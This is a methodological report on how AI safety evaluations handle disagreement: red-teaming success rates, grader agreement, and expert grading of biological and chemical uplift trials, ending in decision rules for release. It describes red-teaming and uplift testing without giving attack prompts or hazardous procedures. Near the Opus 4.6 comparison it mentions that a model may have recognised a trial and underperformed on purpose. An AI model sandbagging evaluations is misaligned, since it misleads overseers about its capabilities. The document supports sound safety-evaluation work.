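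A developer can treat different kinds of disagreement differently. A common standard makes sense for severe harm to other people, while users can reasonably choose the length and tone of their answers. The cases in between are harder. One MultiPref user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and labellers disagreed over whether to prefer an answer that rejected the idea or one that listed methods. For such cases, the developer should write a policy and say who decided it. It should also ask some labellers the same question again later, which would help show whether they hold different views or are just unsure. Ghafouri and colleagues note that even a small set of repeated items is informative.

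## Human red-teaming: what is found and how it is judged

Red-teamers have to find failures before anyone can judge them, whereas people who label preferences are given the answers they judge. Developers often combine both steps in an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the model misbehave. If one team reports 8% and another 16%, we can't tell from the rates alone whether the second team is better at finding failures or its raters count milder answers as failures.

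### Different people find different failures

Usability researchers have long known that people who inspect the same system report different problems, which they call the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped test sessions. Together they reported 93 problems, but all four noticed only 20% of them, and 46% were each reported by only one evaluator. Each evaluator also listed the ten most severe problems, and no problem was on all four lists. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) reports that severe problems were easier to find, but that all four evaluators still noticed only 41% of them.

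Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found that the average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Disagreement occurred among both experienced evaluators and novices. Agreement is usually measured as the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number either found. Sauro collected 33 such results in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, with a median of 27%. The median was 59% in the studies where all evaluators watched the same users, so some of the disagreement comes from what evaluators choose to test and whom they watch, and some from what they notice.

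Red-teaming resembles the studies with lower agreement, because each red-teamer decides what to try. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowdworkers to get harmful answers from Anthropic's early models. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Some workers were much more effective than others, as measured by a model that scored how harmless the answers were. Some repeated one formula with different words filled in, which produced many attempts but probably few new failures.

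Ganguli and colleagues found that their comparisons between models held up after adjusting for these differences between people. But an adjustment can't reveal failures that nobody looked for. The models were trained partly on computer code, yet the dataset contained no attempts to get them to write harmful code. Anthropic staff also found types of failure that the crowdworkers had missed.

### Estimating what nobody found

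Two teams that work separately can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many failures both have missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks. Software engineers began using it for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

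Suppose team A finds 30 failures and team B finds 20, with 6 in common. Team B found 6 of team A's 30 failures, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all failures, its 20 failures are a fifth of the total:

estimated total = 30 × 20 / 6 = 100

Together the teams found 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 different failures, so about 56 remain.

This estimate is usually too low because the formula assumes that a team is equally likely to find every failure. In the invented case below, 30 failures are easy to find and 150 are hard.

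| | Failures that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Hard | 150 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **180** | **30** | **20** | **6** |

The teams again find 30 and 20 failures with 6 in common, so the estimate is still 100, but the true number is 180. Both teams tend to find the easy failures, so their overlap is larger than it would be if all failures were equally easy to find. Separate estimates for each row would give the right totals, but real teams don't know in advance which failures are hard. An estimate based on a single shared failure would also be very uncertain.

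In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared estimates from several versions of the method with the actual number of defects in software documents. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

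The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests medical advice and the other tests privacy, they will share few failures even if together they have found nearly every failure. The estimate depends, too, on who decides whether two reports describe the same failure. Hornbæk and Frøkjær asked 50 novice evaluators and ten experts to match the same set of usability problems, and they disagreed fundamentally about which ones were similar. In the example above, a strict matcher who accepted only four shared failures would raise the estimate to 150, and a looser one who accepted ten would lower it to 60.

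The total is also hard to define for a chatbot, because people can phrase requests in endless ways. The estimate covers at most the kinds of failure that these teams could find with their methods and time. Small overlap between teams with the same task is a good reason to keep looking, but large overlap is weaker evidence that little remains, because both teams may miss the same failures.

When a red team finds nothing, the model may be safe or the team may be weak. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the result is informative only if the team is much more likely to break an unsafe model than a safe one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being unsafe. If the team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure to break this one lowers that chance to 10%. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, the chance falls only to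 40%. A developer therefore needs to know how the team performs on other models, including some with known faults.

### Whether an attack succeeded

Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether people agree on what counts as success. The red-teamers rated their own success from 0 to 4 and reported that about 35% of their attempts succeeded. Three other people then rated each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 for the red-teamer and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers grouped the ratings into success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamer.

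These figures describe models and raters from 2022, but the likely causes still matter. As with its preference labels, Anthropic let people decide what "harmful" meant. The reviewers shared a chat channel where they could ask questions and discuss examples, which may be why they agreed with one another more than with the red-teamers. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that crowdworkers could tell whether instructions for making a weapon or a drug were dangerous.

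Larger panels show how divided people can be over a single conversation. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collects ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the smaller of two sets, 123 Americans of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds each rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. If a rater answered yes to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". In the larger set, 60 to 70 people from India and the United States rated each of 990 conversations.

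Safety experts were much stricter than the American panel. On 30% of the 350 conversations, the expert verdict was "unsafe" but most of the panel chose "safe". The reverse happened on only 4%. As with preference labels, a majority vote can hide a large minority, since a conversation that 40% of people consider unsafe still counts as safe.

It is less clear why the raters disagreed. Each person rated a conversation only once, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences from errors needs more work. Even comparisons between groups depended on the measure used. Latino raters agreed with one another most by one measure, and white raters did by two others.

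Newer studies show that agreement depends on the kind of harm. *DisaBench* (2026) tests AI models for harms to disabled people. Its four raters ranked categories of prompts almost identically by harmfulness, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, so they differed mainly in how strict they were. They agreed much less about whether the models' answers were harmful or safe. Kappa averaged 0.31 and was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18) and highest for physical harm and stereotyping.

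*DisaBench*'s results depended heavily on how split verdicts were counted. Two raters agreed on 382 answers and called 17.5% of them harmful. They disagreed on the other 143, and a fifth person settled these, calling 57 harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. The rate would have been 13% if every split had counted as safe and 40% if every split had counted as harmful.

Agreement also depends on which cases the researchers choose. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people judged 225 prompts, many of them borderline cases that had misled an automatic safety filter. Kappa was 0.55, and raters agreed most on the clearest cases.

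Disagreements over severity are often small. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which reports harm ratings for eight model releases, most splits were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and raters almost never chose opposite ends of the scale. These splits affect the attack success rate if "mildly harmful" counts as a success, but most of them don't if only severe harm counts. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), however, raters often disagreed about the severe end of the scale for one model, Pixtral 12B. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o. As with the strong grant applications, a low alpha may just mean that a model's answers varied little.

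Refusals seem easier to recognise. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports perfect agreement on refusals and 2.5% to 4.7% disagreement on harmful content. But people were checking refusals that software had already flagged, so their agreement wasn't fully independent.

Partial refusals are harder to classify. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) includes answers that decline to give dangerous information but explain how to search for it. The study distinguishes three causes of disagreement: unclear policies, different values, and mistakes in doing the task, such as judging the request instead of the answer. These examples come from AI annotators, so they don't show how often people disagree for each reason.

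### One set of transcripts, three success rates

A success rate can change a great deal with the definition of success, even if raters agree about every transcript. Suppose a team has 200 transcripts in which someone asked a model for harmful content. The table shows their scores under three definitions of success.

| What the model did | Transcripts | It didn't refuse | It did what was asked | Its answer could cause harm |
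|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 140 | no | no | no |
| Gave safe general advice instead | 24 | yes | no | no |
| Complied, but the result was useless or an obvious joke | 20 | yes | yes | no |
| Complied with a usable result | 16 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Success rate** | **200** | **30%** | **18%** | **8%** |

The first definition penalises a model for giving safe advice, though such advice helps an attacker no more than a refusal would. The third is closest to what most people mean by danger, but it needs raters who can tell whether an answer would work.

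Many studies don't state their own definition of harmfulness. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to a model grader.

Wan and colleagues then had eight automatic evaluators judge the same 1,040 answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3. All eight agreed on 928 answers, but 918 of these were failed attacks, and the evaluators disagreed on most of the answers that a human rater counted as successes. For the 520 answers from Llama 3, the attack success rate was 1.9% with one evaluator and 7.7% with another. The first of these evaluators rated Llama 2 easier to attack than Llama 3, the second rated it harder, and the human rater found little difference between the two models.

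Some of these gaps came from definitions and others from errors. The evaluator with the low rate missed 14 answers to requests for misinformation that the human rater counted as successes. The one with the high rate flagged 34 answers that the human rater didn't count, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or other weapons. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. One evaluator scored harm from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted but 1.3% if only a 5 did. The human labels came from one of the researchers, so they are a useful reference but don't prove which verdicts were right.

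An attack's reported success rate also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first rate in effect counted a request as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the second was based on a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. So the two rates don't show which method works better.

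A grader's error rates can also differ between models. As in METR's maintainer study, both kinds of wrong verdict affect the reported rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's answers are harmful and the grader judges about 80% of them all correctly, but it reports a rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if, for the first model, it catches 76% of harmful answers and flags 16% of harmless ones, while for the second it catches 90% and flags 30%. A team that compares models therefore needs to check the grader's errors on each model separately.

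The requests may not be harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a study had classed as prohibited political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

### Automated red-teaming and model graders

Developers also use AI models to search for failures. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) reports that one model found tens of thousands of failures in another, and presents this method as a complement to manual testing. But thousands of successful prompts may all expose the same weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore counts unique failures, checks whether they recur in independent trials, and has experts review a sample for false alarms.

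A model grader can apply the same instructions to every transcript without getting tired, and its verdicts are largely repeatable if its version and settings stay fixed. But different graders apply different standards. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the kappas between pairs of automatic safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, though their average results showed broadly similar trends. Model graders also tend to agree less with people on unclear cases. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa between human and model verdicts of 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

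A grader's apparent accuracy also depends on whose labels researchers use to check it. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged 100 mental-health dialogues, and a model grader agreed with them on 86.8% and 80.0% of the usable ones. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 and 0.39. The published figures imply that the grader agreed on only 4 of the 9 dialogues the first expert called harmless, and 9 of the 23 the second did. It missed little harm but flagged many dialogues the experts considered harmless. The experts also had different standards, with the first calling 90% of dialogues harmful and the second 74%. A developer who adjusted the grader to match one expert would carry that expert's standard into every later test.

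### What a report should disclose

Readers need several facts to interpret a success rate:

- **Team:** how many people or AI systems took part, what expertise they had, how the attempts were divided among them, and how far their findings overlapped.
- **Time and tries:** how many hours they worked and how many answers they could draw for each request.
- **Criterion:** what counted as success, with any cutoff on a scale. For a model grader, this includes its version and instructions.
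- **Raters:** how many people judged each transcript, what they knew about the subject, and whether they judged independently.
- **Splits:** how many verdicts were divided and how the team settled them.

For example, suppose the 8% in the table came from 12 people who worked for 240 hours and tried each of the 200 requests once. Two raters agreed that 10 answers were harmful and disagreed about another 12, of which a third rater called 6 harmful. Readers can then work out that the rate would be 5% if none of the disputed answers counted as harmful and 11% if all did. Wan and colleagues also suggest reporting results from more than one evaluator, which would show whether a comparison between models depends on which evaluator is used.

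Ganguli and colleagues note that most organisations have strong incentives not to share red-teaming results, which may be offensive or embarrassing. Some transcripts could also help attackers. But a developer can publish the size of the team, the hours it worked, the definition it used and the number of cases on which reviewers disagreed without revealing any prompts.

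## Expert grading of dangerous capabilities

Red-team raters decide whether an answer is harmful. Graders in a dangerous-capability evaluation have the harder task of judging how much an answer would help someone who wanted to cause a disaster. Evaluators call this help "uplift", meaning how much more people achieve with a model than without it.

### One trial from task to verdict

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an uplift trial in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The company, which makes models that anyone can download, wanted to know whether its new model, Beam, would help a novice plan a biological attack.

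Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten could use only Beam, and ten only Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Nobody did any laboratory work. One expert graded each plan as pass or fail on 14 weighted indicators. The indicators made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages.

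| Step | What Reflection AI chose | What someone had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A novice who relies on one chatbot | Which attackers matter most |
| Task | A written plan for one known virus | Whether planning is what stops such people |
| Output | Five hours of work by volunteers | How long and hard a real attacker would try |
| Score | One expert and 14 indicators | Whether each step would work, and how much it matters |
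| Comparison | People who used Kimi K3 | What counts as the existing level of risk |
| Verdict | "Limited" risk | How much extra help is too much |

Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

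The trial had no group without a model, so it can't show directly what either model adds to an internet search. But most participants scored zero, and they couldn't have scored lower without a model, so for them the models added nothing that the rubric could detect.

One of the ten novices who used Kimi scored 56, so the true share of novices who would get that far could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The median score of zero is a poor summary of the danger, because a single successful attacker could be enough for a disaster. A second grader should also have checked the plan that scored 56, since the other nine Kimi users averaged only about 1.1 points. The study can't measure agreement between graders because it used only one, and Reflection AI doesn't say whether that expert knew which model each participant had used.

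### Compared with what?

A model's uplift depends on the baseline. Reflection AI compared Beam with a rival model that people could already download. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. The same model could show a large uplift by Anthropic's standard and none by Reflection AI's. Anthropic's baseline is better for tracking how much AI has increased the danger, while Reflection AI's is better for estimating how much danger one more release would add.

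Someone also has to choose the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. No rubric score directly shows whether a model can do that. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the threshold.

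### What Anthropic's graders saw

In one of Anthropic's April trials, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise wrote a protocol for making a virus by a published method. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The six who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

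Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the assisted group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the 18. The graders' strictness probably didn't affect whether the group met this threshold, because more than 58% of the failures they recorded would have to be mistakes for the true average to be below 1.8.

The choice of 1.8 as the threshold matters more. If each of the 18 critical failures occurred independently in 10% of protocols, only 0.9¹⁸ = 15% of protocols would have none. A group at the threshold would therefore still write mostly protocols that don't work. Such a threshold makes sense for an early warning, but another developer could reasonably set it higher or lower.

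Comparisons between models are less reliable. People who used the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those with Opus 4.6, but they had four days to finish instead of three. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that the weaker result with Opus 4.6 may be noise, or that the model may have recognised the trial and underperformed.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and several outside experts graded the plans independently. They judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. One such plan would have been a notable result, but Anthropic doesn't say how it would have handled a split among the graders. Suppose three graders each wrongly accept a bad plan 5% of the time, independently. Over ten bad plans, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% if one grader's acceptance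 is enough (1 − 0.95³⁰), but 7% if at least two must accept the same plan.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows how far experts' ratings can differ. The experts rated uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, while a third expert gave it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

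The huge gap between the ratings may not mean that the experts disagree, because each one developed a scenario with the model and then rated it. Both the performance and the rater changed, as in the British driving retest. The third expert may have been stricter, asked about something harder, or received poor answers by chance. Anthropic could separate these causes by having the experts also grade each other's saved conversations.

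The number of experts affects the threshold too. In April, Anthropic said it would take seriously a possible ability to help with new weapons if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. On a panel of three, all of them would have to give a 4, so one sceptic could keep the threshold from being met.

The table shows what the developers disclosed about their graders.

| Evaluation | Work graded | Graders | Did graders know who used which model? | Agreement |
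|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, Beam | 20 plans | One | Not stated | Can't be measured |
| Anthropic, virus protocols | Protocols by 28 people and from five AI runs | Number not stated | Not stated | Not reported |
| Anthropic, catastrophic scenarios | Plans by ten people | Several | Everyone used the same model | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 red-teaming | Each expert's own scenario | The expert who wrote it | Yes | Can't be measured |

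*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on experts' qualitative judgments without control groups, randomisation or predefined statistical thresholds. This criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's protocol trial, which had a control group and a numerical benchmark. But without a measure of agreement between graders, readers can't tell how much a protocol's score depended on who graded it.

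### Who grades which plans

A poor assignment of graders can hide a real uplift. Suppose people without a model write plans worth 40 points on average, and people with one write plans worth 50. One grader scores every plan five points too high, and another scores every plan five points too low. If the first grades all the plans written without the model and the second grades all the plans written with it, both groups average 45.

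| Who grades | Without the model | With the model | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect graders | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Lenient grader takes the first group, strict grader the second | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Strict grader takes the first group, lenient grader the second | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| Both graders score every plan | 40 | 50 | 10 |

In the last row, every grader rates both groups, so a grader's strictness affects both equally. Anthropic used this design in a September exercise in which five teams planned a defence against a crop disease and the same graders rated every team. When experts are too scarce for this, each can grade a random half of each group's plans. Some plans can go to two graders to measure agreement and link their scores, as is done with medical examiners.

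Having each grader score both groups keeps a grader's strictness from biasing the difference between the groups, but it doesn't correct their absolute scores. If both graders were five points too strict, the uplift would still be 10 points, but the assisted group would average 45 instead of 50 and miss a threshold of 50. Mixing in responses with already agreed scores, as school exam boards do, would reveal this error.

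Crossing also can't remove a bias against one group. If both graders take four points off any plan they think an AI helped write, the assisted plans average 46 and the uplift shrinks to 6. Blinding prevents this only if graders can't guess which plans were assisted. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered biology questions with and without AI models. The assisted answers averaged about 38 words longer, and the share with step-by-step lists was 22 percentage points higher.

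Evaluators could put every plan into the same template before grading, as long as this doesn't change the content. They could then ask graders to guess which plans had AI help. If half the plans had AI help and graders guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

### Few experts and secret rubrics

Few people are qualified to grade dangerous capabilities. In April, Anthropic had two experts test the help its model gives with chemical weapons. Experts in such a small field may also have learned the same habits and mistakes. If the errors of three experts correlate at 0.4, the formula Kohli used for model graders gives them the evidential value of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or about 1.7, independent experts.

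Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find these shared errors. The specialists who wrote Reflection AI's rubric left out several key indicators so that the rubric wouldn't help an attacker. This was sensible, but a plan could get full marks and still fail in a laboratory. The rubric also wouldn't measure any help that a model gave with the omitted steps.

Outside testers often measure something other than capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the company's GPT-5.6 models as having High biological and chemical capability. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the most powerful of these models refused 66% of high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. These figures measure how often the model declines to help, not how useful its help would be.

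*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these evaluations, includes guidance on uplift studies and notes that no single study can answer every question about a threat. Developers could go further by letting security-cleared outsiders, for example from a national AI security institute, regrade a random sample of the plans, and by publishing how often the two sets of grades agreed.

### When the model knows more than the grader

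Zhang and Knight's team believes that AI is reaching a point where even human experts can't reliably evaluate it. Several of Anthropic's experts found that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may simply have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found yields and doses that were guesses, and users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes. A grader without enough expertise might also reject a workable method just because it is unfamiliar.

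In the September crop-disease exercise, graders couldn't reliably tell teams with a plant-disease specialist from teams with a general microbiologist, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closed the gap in expertise, but the graders may also have missed differences that would matter in practice. Every team used AI, so the exercise doesn't show how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it.

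### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has an answer key, so experts do not need to grade every answer. It covers practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no others. The current version has 279 questions, 107 of which need no images.

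Virologists who took the test got about 22% of the questions right. In Zhang and Knight's study, novices scored 5% with only the internet and 28% with AI models. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% without human help.

The experts' low score partly reflects the harsh scoring, which counts a question as right only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If a question has seven statements and a virologist has an independent 80% chance of judging each one correctly, the virologist will get the whole question right 0.8⁷ = 21% of the time. Under the same assumptions, Mythos 5.1's 58% would require 92.5% accuracy per statement, so a 12.5-point gap on single statements becomes a 37-point gap on whole questions. The virologists also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues.

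The answer key still depends on expert judgment. Reflection AI reports that virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, but gives no figure for how often they agreed on the answers. Two virologists who each judged 80% of the statements correctly would agree on all seven statements in a question only about 7% of the time. Measuring how often virologists who hadn't seen the key agreed on individual statements would help show whether the questions are hard or the answers are disputed.

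Software can also change the results. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. Developers can make their scores easier to compare by using the same software. Reflection AI and Zhang's team, for example, both used Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed.

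Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average. Its recent models score more than twice that, so the threshold is now of little use for comparing new models.

### Laboratory steps and working exploits

A good written plan doesn't show that a person could carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical performance of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in.

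Instruments measured most of the results, for example by counting living cells. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled both groups' samples together, so the staff who assessed them didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which makes it weak evidence that the models didn't help. People with AI got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

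Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, both far too high. The researchers had also expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, but more than half succeeded even without AI. The later tasks were harder than expected. If experts misjudge which steps stop beginners, the weights in their rubrics may also be wrong.

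Researchers still have to make judgments when they measure results with an instrument. After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. They also had to choose which participants to count. Among all participants, 69% with AI and 55% without it succeeded in growing cells, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant.

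The tasks also differ from a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. The models are now more than a year old, so the trial is more useful as a method for testing current models than as an estimate of their risk.

Written and laboratory studies can give very different impressions of how much AI helps novices. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17% in Zhang and Knight's computer-based tasks, but had no clear effect on task completion in Hong's laboratory study. Both groups in Hong's study named YouTube as the most helpful resource. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

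Results are easier to check in cybersecurity, where OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating. A tester can run an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and see whether it gives control of the target machine. The result doesn't depend on how strict a grader is, but someone still has to decide whether the target resembles a real network, with defenders who may notice the attack.

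Automatic checks can misgrade answers if their criteria are flawed. Anthropic warns that the scoring of one DNA-design test may reject valid approaches and accept designs that wouldn't work biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

### Can model graders replace the experts?

Reflection AI used three AI models to grade answers to World-Class Biology, a test with 96 difficult open-ended questions. Each model compared the answer with an expert's explanation and rubric, and the majority vote determined the grade. A model can grade answers this way even when it couldn't answer the question itself, much as a teaching assistant can mark an exam from a good answer sheet.

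But all three models on the jury were also among the 13 that Reflection AI compared, so each helped grade its own answers. In its description of the test, Reflection AI also doesn't report how often the jury agreed with human experts.

Model graders are less suitable for original plans, which have no answer sheet. The same jury scored a DNA-design task. Beam often used strategies that weren't in the rubric, and the jury gave these attempts little or no credit. Reflection AI attributes the low scores to Beam's choice of strategies. That may be right, but a jury that follows a rubric can't show whether an unlisted strategy would have worked.

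Models could still save experts a lot of time. A model could split a long plan into claims, check figures against published sources and flag contradictions. An expert would then judge the flagged claims and a random sample of the others, and decide whether the plan as a whole would work.

Evaluators can test this arrangement by planting known errors in plans. If experts find 12 of 20 fatal errors alone and 18 with a model's help, the model is useful. Evaluators should also include correct plans, to check that the model's help doesn't lead experts to reject plans that work.

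## From disagreement to a deployment decision

A developer eventually has to release, restrict or withhold a model, even if its graders still disagree. Anthropic's three chemistry experts in effect gave ratings of 3, 3 and 0, which average 2, a score none of them chose. A decision rule sets in advance what a split like this will lead to, so nobody can choose how to handle the ratings to get the answer they want.

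### Leaving a margin below the threshold

Suppose an evaluation has a danger threshold of 50 points, and a model scores 44 with a standard error of 4. If errors follow a normal distribution, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true score is:

44 + 1.645 × 4 = 50.6

The bound is above 50, so the evaluators can't rule out danger at this level of confidence, even though the score is below the threshold.

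Laboratories that check products against a specification have the same problem. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from an international committee on measurement, covers how to allow for uncertainty in these checks. One method is a guard band, which Morehouse's *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) defines as the interval between the limit for the true value and the stricter limit for the measured value. In the example, the guard band is 1.645 × 4 = 6.6 points wide, so a model must score 43.4 or less to pass, and a score of 44 falls just inside the band and does not pass.

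A wider band protects the public from unsafe models but holds back more models that are safe. ISO/IEC (2012) call the two dangers consumer's risk and producer's risk, and advise choosing the limit to balance them.

Whether the band lies above or below the threshold determines who bears the burden of proof. If a developer had to withhold a model only when the evidence established danger, the limit would be 56.6 instead of 43.4. The measurement can't settle the question for scores between those two limits, so the decision depends on the burden of proof.

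Errors that graders share can make the band too narrow. Suppose four graders have individual errors with a standard deviation of 7 and a shared error with a standard deviation of 4, perhaps because they trained on the same exemplars. The spread between their scores reflects only the individual errors, so the evaluators calculate a standard error of 7 / √4 = 3.5. The upper bound is then 49.8, and the model passes. The real standard error is √(3.5² + 4²) = 5.3, which gives a bound of 52.7. Even with a thousand such graders, the model would fail, because the shared error alone keeps the bound at 50.6.

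### What each mistake costs

A 95% bound is a convention, and nothing about dangerous capabilities makes 95% the right figure. A cost rule derives the figure from the consequences. Let p be the probability that the model is above the danger threshold, H the average harm from releasing such a model, and W the cost of withholding a model, mainly the benefits people lose. Releasing costs pH on average and withholding costs W, so withholding is cheaper when:

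pH > W, or p > W / H

The model that scored 44 is 1.5 standard errors below the threshold. If every true score seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that its true score is above 50 is 6.7%. Withholding the model is better if releasing it with a true score above 50 would be more than 15 times as bad as withholding it. The table shows the highest score that would still justify release for several values of this ratio.

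| Harm compared with the cost of withholding | Withhold if the probability of danger exceeds | Highest score for release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 50.0 |
| 20 times | 5% | 43.4 |
| 100 times | 1% | 40.7 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 37.6 |

Anyone who uses a 95% guard band treats the harm as 20 times as bad as withholding the model. That ratio may be reasonable for a model that writes insulting messages, but it is hard to defend for one that could help someone start a pandemic.

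The public and the developer may also disagree about the ratio. A developer loses revenue when it withholds a model, while other people suffer most of the harm if the model is dangerous. Suppose the harm is 100 times the cost of withholding, but the developer expects to bear only a tenth of that harm. The developer would then release the model whenever the probability of danger was below 10%, although the right limit for everyone together would be 1%.

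Estimates of H for a catastrophe are mostly guesswork, which is a serious objection to the rule. But a developer that refuses to estimate H still implicitly assumes some ratio whenever it releases a model, and stating that ratio lets other people dispute it.

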